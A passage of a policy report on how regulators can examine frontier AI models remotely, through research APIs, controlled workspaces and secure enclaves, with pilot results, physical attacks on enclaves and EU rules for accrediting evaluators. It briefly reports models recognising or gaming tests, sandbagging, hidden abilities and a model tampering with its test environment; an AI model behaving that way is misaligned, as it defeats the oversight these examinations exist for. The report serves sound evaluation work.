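Activations alone can be enough to reconstruct weights. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to get y = Wx. If x has 8,192 entries, anyone with 8,192 sufficiently different examples of x and the matching y can solve for W. They would have to export at least as much data as the table contains, so a cap on total output slows this attack too. By contrast, Casper and colleagues think a developer could share a small subset of the weights themselves without much risk.

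### Which functions researchers need

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the most detailed study of what such an API should offer. It draws on an analysis of 66 AI safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. Only six of the papers relied entirely on an API, and five of those evaluated models' behaviour. None of the 25 papers on models' internal workings relied entirely on an API. Most of these used open models or were written by employees of the company that had built the model.

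Seven interviewees, all from universities, said that lack of access decided which projects they could pursue. Eight complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human ratings, and learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way. A regulator that made the same mistake could order a developer to fix the wrong thing.

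They recommend five functions beyond ordinary querying:

| Function | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Information about the model's size, training data and fine-tuning | Explaining a behaviour as well as recording it |
| Log-probabilities and a choice of how the model picks each word | Calculating standard measures and finding behaviour that one setting hides |
| Versions that stay available after newer models appear | Repeating a test and comparing models |
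| Fine-tuning on the researcher's own examples | Finding abilities that appear only after further training |
| Families of models that differ in one respect, such as size | Isolating the cause of a behaviour |

Bucknall and Trager left reading and changing a model's internals off their list because the internals were sensitive and the methods for using them were immature. Auditing research now routinely uses probes and steering, though with mixed results, so a regulator writing a list today would probably include both kinds of access.

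One possible compromise is for a server to set part of the model to zero, so that the examiner sees how the replies change without learning the original values.

### How a controlled workspace works

In a controlled workspace, the examiner connects through a remote desktop, which sends keystrokes to the developer's network and returns a picture of the screen. The workspace has no internet connection, and the developer blocks copying and pasting to the examiner's own computer. The examiner brings in code and test data through a folder that the developer scans for malicious software. They can then write programs that read or change the model's internals, and use the results to decide what to try next. To take a result out, they put it in an export folder, where a reviewer releases, trims or rejects it.

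A controlled workspace suits exploratory work better than a research API because the examiner does not have to know in advance which operations they will need. It is harder to secure, since unfamiliar code runs close to the weights. The developer also cannot see the examiner's office, where someone could photograph a training method on the screen.

Either design can start by giving the examiner a full copy of a mock model that stands in for the real one. With a "flexible query" API, as Casper and colleagues call it, the examiner writes and debugs a test on mock versions of the model and its data, then submits the finished code for the developer to run on the real ones. British health researchers already work this way on OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patient records. They write their code against dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and trained staff check the results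 before release.

A mock model can show that the test code runs, but not what it will find, because some behaviours appear only in the largest models. Read and colleagues (2026) found signs that two open models, with about 750 billion and one trillion parameters, recognised or gamed tests, but they did not find the same in smaller models. An examiner may therefore need several rounds on the real model before the test measures anything useful. Each round also gives the developer a complete copy of the test to read.

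### Tools for reading internals on a server

Engineering is no longer a serious obstacle to remote access. The UK AI Security Institute has published vLLM-Lens, Alan Cooney's free add-on to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. It lets a user send an ordinary prompt and request activations along with the reply, or steer the model while it is answering.

The institute's paper *vLLM-Lens* reports that collecting activations made the model about 20% slower than running vLLM alone. The researchers used 16 chips to test three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, and the test took under four and a half minutes. These results would make it hard for a developer to argue that reading activations from a model of that size is impractical.

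The tool has two important limits for a regulator. It reads and changes only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, so it does not supply gradients. It also returns raw activations without an export check, because its users already hold the weights of the open models they study. A developer would have to add the gateway and the filter.

*vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes a similar tool from IBM, whose uses include detecting hallucinations and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads). nnsight is more flexible and can send a researcher's code to run on another machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, uses nnsight to give researchers remote access to the internals of large open models. The service shows that remote work on internals is practical, but the weights it hosts are already public, so it doesn't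 have to keep them secret.

### One request from submission to export

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a closed model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The model has the same dimensions as Llama 3.3 70B, and the developer limits exports to 20 megabytes a day. The examiner has 3,000 conversations, half tests and half ordinary use, each with a 100-token reply, and asks for the activations at layer 40 to train a probe.

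The gateway accepts the request, but under the rate limit, exporting the activations for every token, 4.9 gigabytes in all, would take 246 days. Averaging them over each reply reduces the export to 49 megabytes, which would take three days. But if the activations show signs of the model detecting the test at only one or two tokens, averaging may hide them, and the examiner could wrongly conclude that the model does not detect it.

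The examiner can avoid this by training the probe on the developer's server, using every token, and exporting only the scores. But the examiner must then put the labels that mark which conversations are tests on the server, where the developer can read them. Working within the export limit that protects the weights therefore exposes the examiner's method to the developer.

Suppose the probe works, and the examiner asks to export the 20 highest-scoring replies to check that the probe is reacting to signs of a test and not to something trivial, such as prompt length. A human reviewer removes three of the replies because they describe how the developer trained the model. If those three were the clearest examples, the regulator's evidence is weaker, and a reader of its report could not tell.

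Finally, the examiner requests the products of weights and activations to find out which parts of the model produce the signal. The gateway blocks the request because the products could reveal the weights. The server could instead do the calculation internally and return only the names of the ten most important components. If the developer refuses that too, the examiner can report that the model recognises tests, but not how it does so.

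Casper and colleagues conclude that someone should rule on a developer's objections to specific requests. In a voluntary examination, that person would have to be independent of the developer. A regulator with legal powers can rule on objections itself, but it needs staff who understand why a list of products is riskier than a list of names.

### The developer can read the tests and change the replies

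The main weakness of both designs is that the examiner works on a machine the developer controls. A research API exposes the examiner's prompts to the developer, as an ordinary API does. In a workspace, the developer can also read the examiner's code, scoring rules and abandoned attempts, which together reveal more about the test than the prompts do.

The European Commission can order a developer to disable logging, but an examiner working remotely cannot confirm that the developer has complied. Even with logging disabled, prompts pass through network equipment and working memory, and may remain in crash reports or backups. The Commission could demand access to the hosting infrastructure and inspect the settings, but an administrator could change them after the inspection.

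A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts or train on them and set a penalty for doing so, but this deters only a developer that expects someone to notice a breach. The examiner can make training on the prompts easier to detect by planting invented facts in the test questions, such as the birthplace of a chemist who never existed. If the developer's next model can state that birthplace, the questions almost certainly ended up in its training data. If it can't, the examiner has learned little, because the developer may have studied the questions without training on them.

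Decoy questions make the real ones less useful to a developer that reads them. An examiner could mix 100 real questions with 9,900 written by an AI model, and score the replies at their own office so that the developer never learns which ones counted. Using decoys in this way requires a hundred times as many queries, which a rate limit may not allow. It also does little for white-box tests that have to be scored on the developer's server.

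None of this stops the developer from changing the replies the examiner receives. The developer could route the examiner's account to a more cautious version of the model, and it would not need logs to do this because the login identifies the examiner. A contract can forbid this too, but detecting it requires technical checks on the model.

### Lessons from researchers' access to platform data

The EU already has detailed rules for remote access to companies' confidential material. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers study internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that OpenAI now falls under the DSA as well, because the EU has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Researchers can request data on matters such as recommendations and content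 moderation, but the published examples do not include model weights.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which took effect in October 2025. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a "reasoned request", and can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The request specifies how the platform must provide the data. It may require a "secure processing environment", a controlled workspace that the platform or another company runs.

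Several of the rules deal with problems that a remote examination of a model would also face:

| Problem | DSA rule |
|---|---|
| The workspace is too slow | The operator must provide enough computing power for the project |
| The company bans the software that researchers normally use | It may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the request says so |
| The company pleads commercial secrecy | This can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal |
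| Researchers cannot interpret what they receive | The company must supply documentation, such as codebooks and records of changes |
| The company disputes the regulator's decision | It can propose mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline |

Mediation can still cause delay. The platform has five working days to request mediation, the two sides have 20 to begin it, and the process can last another 40. The total can reach 65 working days, more than three times the code of practice's 20-day minimum for most model evaluations.

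Early applications have moved slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria, including proof of adequate security. A Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May and that nobody had yet received any data.

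Much of that delay came from vetting the researchers. The Commission's own staff would not need that vetting before examining a model, but outside experts might, so the Commission should approve a pool of them in advance.

Undefined terms have also caused trouble. The DSA never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by interpreting the term as aggregated, anonymised datasets that they define themselves. The AI Act's rules leave "internal access" and "system state" undefined, so a developer could offer summary statistics when the examiner expected activations. The Commission can prevent this by listing the exact operations in its access decision.

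The DSA also takes the opposite approach to logging. The operator of a secure environment must record who used it, in enough detail to audit everything they did. If another company runs the environment, the platform does not have to hold those records. A regulator could keep an examiner's test questions from an AI developer in the same way, but the developer would have to put its weights on another company's machines. Few developers would agree to that unless the hardware stopped the operator from reading the weights.

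## Remote examination inside a secure enclave

With a research API or a controlled workspace, whoever runs the machine can read the examiner's questions. A secure enclave prevents this by encrypting its memory. The examiner sends in the questions, the developer sends in the weights, and the enclave can run the test without revealing either to the other side. Bucknall and colleagues explored such hardware as a possible solution to this mutual privacy problem. In 2026 Google let two outside evaluators try this method on one of its commercial models.

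### How an enclave works

Trask and colleagues begin with a customer who rents a computer from a cloud company. The company could read everything in the machine's memory, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results. An enclave makes both much harder.

The enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key so that outsiders can tell a genuine chip from an imitation. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a signature no longer proves that a statement came from a genuine chip.

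The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system cannot read the protected memory. Debugging tools do not work inside the enclave, so an administrator cannot use them to watch or alter a running program.

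Encryption does not show which program is running, so the chip also measures the software. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the application, and each layer measures the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the complete set of hashes to produce a statement called the attestation.

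A hash is only useful to someone who knows which software produces it. Programmers can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then build the software and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. An examiner without the skills to do this can rely on someone else, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

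The examiner sends data only after checking that the manufacturer's certificate is valid, that every hash matches its expected value, and that the attestation contains a random number the examiner has just chosen. The random number stops the host from reusing an old attestation. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, which the examiner uses to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave.

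The lowest layers of firmware are closed-source, so users cannot rebuild them and have to trust Intel or AMD. Attestation shows which version of the firmware is running, and an examiner can reject one that lacks a recent security fix. A zero-knowledge proof differs mainly in that it doesn't require trust in the manufacturer, because it verifies a computation by mathematics alone.

### Why two users need more than an enclave

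An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. In an examination, the regulator and the developer share the enclave and do not trust each other. The chip would attest to whatever program it runs, even one that copied every test question to the developer.

Trask and colleagues explain the first part of the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then submits a balance. The puzzle is easy because the program contains no secrets.

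The programs used in an examination can be secret too. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal the model's design, and the examiner's grading code reveals the test method. Both consist of small, well-known operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, so Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list excludes anything that could open a network connection or write data where it might leave the enclave. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts when each side submits its code. An examiner can then approve inference code they cannot read, knowing that it cannot send the test questions out.

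This method protects the examiner's questions better than the developer's weights. The enclave has to send results to the examiner, and if the examiner's hidden code can read the weights, it can disguise the weights as test scores with simple arithmetic. Trask and colleagues therefore also require that the functions on the examiner's list cannot leak the developer's secrets. This requirement is manageable when the examiner's code only submits prompts and collects replies. For white-box work, deciding which functions are safe is as hard as it is for a research API, where a product of a weight and an activation can reveal the weight.

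One safeguard is to put the export limit inside the enclave, in code that both the regulator and the developer can read and approve. The code counts outgoing data and can enforce the limit without anyone reading the results. The developer then can't have a person check what leaves, so the limit has to be strict enough to work without that check.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The two organisations worked with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, free software that lets people run computations on data they cannot see. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud,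 using an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models.

The participants agreed on the test, approved it and ran it during a single call, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. The human steps took the other 96% or so of the time, even though the participants had no real secrets to protect and everyone they needed was on the call. Participants said they would like a simpler sign that the result was secure, similar to the padlock in a web browser.

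The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher. That did not matter for GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a commercial model.

### The Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which both sides had real secrets. When Google released the model in 2025, it described it as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family.

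The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested the model first. It used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. AVERI's selection covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

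The model ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and a single H100. The inference code exchanged data with other programs through a channel that exists only inside the machine. PySyft managed the process, which has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
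2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to develop against.
5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
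6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both have approved, and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The partners published the method but no safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential, mostly qualitative report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether hiding the prompts from Google affected the results. Google and AVERI could have investigated this by also running prompts Google had already seen and comparing the model's behaviour on the two sets.

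The pilots show that a leading developer's lawyers, engineers and security staff can agree to such a test. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing speed as the main difficulty, as the 2024 trial had suggested. A regulator could save time by having standard code approved in advance and reusing it for every developer.

### Replies but no internals

Trask and colleagues' diagram of the design shows only aggregate results leaving the enclave, but in the pilot AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. The full text helps an evaluator spot evasive or partly harmful answers that a score would not reveal.

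The evaluators still had only black-box access. They received no activations or gradients and did not fine-tune the model. The enclave made an ordinary kind of test more confidential, which is valuable when the test questions are dangerous to circulate. But it would not have helped an examiner who wanted to train a probe or check whether the model was hiding an ability.

In its account of the pilot, which MINT Research summarises, AVERI urges policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep, secure access. The pilot is good evidence that access can be secure, but it does not show that deep access is practical.

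It is also harder to keep the prompts and replies secret from the developer if the regulator wants to act on the result. Google could not check whether AVERI had graded the replies fairly, which hardly matters for a confidential report that nobody uses against the company. But a developer facing a fine in the EU has a right to see the evidence, so its outside lawyers and experts would probably get to read the prompts and replies. The regulator would then have to treat those prompts as exposed and have others ready for the next examination.

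### Google on both sides

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat one, and that they have little reason to do so. The cloud company in the pilots was Google, the very party from which the evaluators were hiding their questions. The pilots also departed from Trask and colleagues' own design in three ways, each of which required more trust in Google:

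| Design | Pilot with AVERI |
|---|---|
| Each side can read the other's code or confirm that hidden parts call only permitted functions | Some of Google's proprietary code remained unread and unchecked |
| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software and get the same hash | Google publishes the operating system's source and expected hashes, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because they include private signing keys |
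| Each side verifies the attestation for itself | Google's services signed and verified it |

Trask and colleagues disclose all of this. Rewriting the inference code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering for the project, and AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted it. But Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write without qualification in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google would have had to tamper with its own software to see them.

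The enclave still protects prompts much better than an ordinary API, where they can end up in training data by accident. Reading them in the pilots would have taken deliberate sabotage, which is riskier for a company and harder to excuse. A regulator with more at stake than AVERI could ask an independent organisation to build the operating system and verify the attestation.

Google also took less risk than other developers might have to, because its weights stayed on its own infrastructure. The pilots therefore do not show that a developer would load its weights into an enclave on another company's cloud or a regulator's machine. The 2024 design allows any party, including an outsider, to act as host, but Anthropic never had to decide whether to trust an outsider with real weights.

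Google operated the cloud, so it could also have stopped the test. The risk is limited because a developer that cannot see the replies does not know when a test is going badly. Stopping a test could still cause delays, so an access decision should require the developer to restart an interrupted run.

Running the largest models this way will take more than one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Trask and colleagues plan to connect many enclaves with encrypted links. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal confidential details of the model. The choice of hardware can also reveal information about a model's size, which developers may regard as secret. For example, a model that runs on a single H100 is probably smaller than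 80 gigabytes.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain advanced models during cybersecurity tests. If a model tried to alter its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. However, the measurements they describe happen as the software loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring while it runs to catch a model that changed something later.

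### Reading internals inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested the deeper access that the Gemini pilots lacked. Alejandro Tlaie, who has written with Farrell about securing such evaluations (Tlaie and Farrell), worked on a design that lets an examiner record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to its inputs and see which of its specialised parts handle each piece of text. Controls restrict and monitor what the examiner takes out.

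With ordinary remote access, a regulator training a probe must either export the model's activations or expose the labelled test conversations to the developer. A secure enclave could avoid both by keeping the labels encrypted and running the probe inside, where it can use the activations for every token. Only the probe's scores have to leave the enclave.

For the test, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. It read the model's activations with the AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens tool. The test measured speed and put no secrets at risk, because the weights were already public.

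The computers belonged to Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave hosting. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, by Tinfoil's McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), reports that confidential mode added 33 to 38% to the running time, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary inference. In the paper's more detailed results, only the 33% figure is for GLM-5.1, and the 38% appears to come from another model.

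The extra delay comes from communication between the machine's main processor and its AI chips. Each token the model generates requires hundreds of instructions to an AI chip. vLLM, the program that runs the model, normally records this sequence of instructions once, so that the processor can replay it with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens has to run its own code at each layer to copy the activations, and a replay would skip that code. The tool therefore turns recording off, and the processor has to send the instructions one at a time.

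In confidential mode, each instruction has to pass through an encrypted staging area. The delay is small for one instruction but adds up over hundreds. Calculations inside the AI chip run at full speed because data there does not need this extra encryption.

McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this explanation by turning recording off without using vLLM-Lens:

| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
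|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with recording | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% (about 7% for GLM-5.1) |
| vLLM without recording | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% (33% for GLM-5.1) |

Turning recording off accounts for nearly all of the increase, and the tool's own code adds at most a few percentage points. A better version could leave recording on for the layers the examiner is not studying.

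The percentages also leave out the effect of the tool that reads activations, which slows the model more than encryption does. Even in ordinary mode, the tool makes the model take about three and a half times as long. An examiner who moved from plain querying on an ordinary machine to reading activations in an enclave would wait nearly five times as long. The AI Security Institute measured a slowdown of only about 20% from collecting activations, so the effect evidently depends heavily on the workload.

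*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports Tinfoil's broader measurements, in which the overhead of confidential mode for ordinary inference ranged from about 1% to more than 100%. Software that its makers had adapted to confidential mode had the lowest overhead. The highest was for Kimi K2.6, a large open model. When it answered one short request at a time on eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, the wait for each token rose by 118%. With 32 long requests at once, the increase was 49%, because the chips did more calculation for each trip through the staging area.

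An examiner with a fixed list of prompts can keep the overhead low by running them in large batches. Exploratory work has more overhead because the examiner has to see one result before deciding what to try next. Fine-tuning was 18% to 32% slower inside the enclave. The slowdown was greater for LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, because it does less calculation at each step.

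Most of these figures come from a single run in each setting. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in showing that enclaves are practical, though it has published results that would put some customers off. The overheads look tolerable for an official examination, since a test that takes a third longer is usually still worth running.

In confidential mode, Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, take about twice as long to issue each instruction, while the newer Blackwell chips take about three and a half times as long. However, Hopper does not encrypt the links between chips, as Blackwell does. Pour Demain's eight H200s therefore exchanged parts of their calculations unencrypted, and someone with access to the server might be able to intercept this data.

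The examiner could also be a language model running inside the enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes using an open model this way to make agreed checks on a company's internal practices. The model could read training data or incident records and release only the answer to a question both sides had approved. METR's investigators at OpenAI might have wanted this, since they had to rely on OpenAI's own model to read transcripts. But the developer supplies the material and knows which open model will read it, so it could look for wording that misleads that model, and nobody outside would see the text that caused the mistake.

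### Physical attacks

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require placing a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. The board for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on the type in current servers. An attacker must open the machine and, for TEE.fail, also control its operating system.

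Manufacturers use a fast form of memory encryption that always turns the same data in the same place into the same encrypted value. TEE.fail used these repeated values to recover secret keys, including ones that Intel's processors use for attestation. An attacker with those keys can forge a valid attestation for an unprotected machine. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could make AI workloads appear to run in Nvidia's confidential mode when they did not.

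Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to resist someone with physical access to the hardware, and leave that protection to whoever secures the building. Flaws exploited through software are easier to deal with. StackWarp, an attack on AMD enclaves published in January 2026, requires only an administrator's control of the host, and AMD responded with updates. An examiner can require updated firmware and check its version in the attestation, but the attestation does not show whether someone has fitted a circuit board.

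The attacks undermine Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees. TEE.fail shows that a host with the right equipment may not need the chip maker's help. The Gemini pilots used TDX, the Intel technology that the TEE.fail researchers attacked, although nobody has suggested that Google carried out such an attack.

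The manufacturers' reply makes sense for a normal cloud customer, whose host has guards, a reputation to protect and no interest in the customer's data. It is much less reassuring when the developer owns the building, because the guards then work for the party from which the examiner is hiding the questions. Who has to worry depends on who holds the machine:

| Host | What a physical attack by the host could expose | Who has to trust the host |
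|---|---|---|
| Developer | The examiner's questions and methods; the host could also falsify replies | Examiner |
| Regulator | The weights and inference code | Developer |
| Independent cloud company | Both sides' secrets | Both |

A developer already has its own weights, so letting it host the enclave keeps them as safe as they were before. But it could try to read the test questions, or forge the attestation and answer with a more cautious model. The equipment for this is cheap, but several employees would have to know about the scheme, and any of them could report it. Most developers would probably not take that risk to learn some test questions. Volkswagen's engineers, however, built software to cheat an official test, and a developer might be tempted to cheat if failing a test would keep its most profitable model off the market.

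A short site visit could make such an attack much harder. The regulator's staff could choose a server, check its memory slots, seal the case and record the chip's identity, then do the rest of the examination remotely. This would not help if the developer had already extracted the chip's keys, because they would still work after the server was sealed. To avoid this, the regulator could buy a new server and have it delivered straight to the developer's site. The developer would want to inspect it for hidden devices before loading any weights, and both sides could then seal it together.

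## Accredited third parties

Most of the methods described so far need specialists to train the probes, check the enclave's code and notice when a set of transcripts is incomplete. The European Commission's evaluation unit is small, so outsiders will probably have to do much of this work, either on the developer's premises or remotely. Accreditation lets a regulator decide in advance which outside bodies are fit to do it.

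### How accreditation works

Many industries accredit the laboratories and inspectors that regulators rely on. In Britain, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses laboratories that test food, blood and building materials. For examiners of AI models, the usual procedure would have seven steps:

1. A government, regulator or standards body sets the criteria.
2. The applicant proves its competence. Assessors check its staff's qualifications, watch them carry out a test, and give them samples for which the assessors already know the correct result.
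3. The applicant discloses who owns it, who pays it and which of its staff have worked for the companies it would examine.
4. The assessors check its security, including where it stores results and who can log in.
5. The accreditor approves the applicant for a defined scope, such as running tests through an API but not working with activations.
6. The regulator appoints an approved body for a particular examination, and the body reports its findings to the regulator.
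7. The accreditor reassesses the body at intervals, and can suspend or withdraw its approval.

The second step is the hardest for AI. Assessors can send a medical laboratory a blood sample with a known sugar level to test its accuracy, but nobody has a leading AI model whose dangers are fully known. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

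Auditing games could provide a partial substitute. An accreditor could give each applicant several models, some with a hidden behaviour planted in them, and count the applicant's misses and false alarms. The pass mark could not be very high yet, because even the specialists in the sandbagging game got most of their models wrong.

By early December 2026, neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had a working scheme to accredit bodies that examine the internals of advanced models. The EU AI Act provides for approved inspection bodies, called notified bodies, but they assess certain high-risk AI systems and have no role in examining general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. OpenAI also said in November that there were no standards for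 embedded evaluation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The six American companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December therefore have no official list to choose from.

### What EU law requires of outside experts

Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's implementing regulation apply several elements of accreditation to the independent experts the Commission appoints. These experts can evidently be organisations, because the regulation refers to an expert's ownership, management and personnel.

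Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to appoint an expert:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest that sets out the selection criteria. It may use such a call to create a standing list, and then choose experts from the list without another selection procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the AI Office's scientific panel.
- It can use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

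The standing list comes closest to accreditation, because the Commission can vet experts before it has a case. After a serious incident, it could appoint someone from the list immediately, whereas a new call might take months. However, the regulation does not require a practical test, limit each expert to a defined scope, or set how often the Commission must reassess the experts. The Commission could add all three requirements in the call for the list.

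When assessing an expert's independence under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. The Commission must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert has to declare its interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

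This look-back would affect nearly everyone with relevant experience. For example, the nonprofit research lab Transluce has a six-week contract to work at OpenAI from early December 2026, which should end around mid-January 2027. If the Commission looked back exactly 12 months, it would have to consider that contract in any evaluation of any developer until mid-January 2028. METR has more ties. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR has since taken on further work at two of them.

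The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so they do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have excluded most of the organisations that have examined closed models. But the regulation does not specify how much weight to give a tie, or whether an unpaid contract matters less than a paid one, so developers and experts will have to wait for the first appointments to find out.

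The Commission must assess whether the expert has, or has access to, information security protocols, and the expert must maintain suitable protocols throughout the appointment. The regulation does not name a standard such as RAND's SL3. The EU treaties also require experts to keep professional secrets, even after their work ends. METR, an outside evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

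A developer can send the Commission "reasoned observations" if it believes that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria, which cover expertise, independence and the ability to work accurately and objectively, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, which few objections are likely to do. The regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection, so developers have little to gain from objecting to cause delay. The clause on dismissal mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, although paragraph 5 provides for them.

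The Commission may also end an appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Poor work is not a separate ground for dismissal, though it could lead to dismissal if a developer proved that the expert lacked the required ability. But a developer has no reason to complain about an expert who overlooks its faults, so the Commission should write quality requirements into each expert's contract.

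### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers voluntarily set up the deepest outside examinations of late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such access is necessary because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model alone.

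Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, which include the consulting company Accenture. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

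Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers tests of models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies had already announced a joint effort in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

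OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November:

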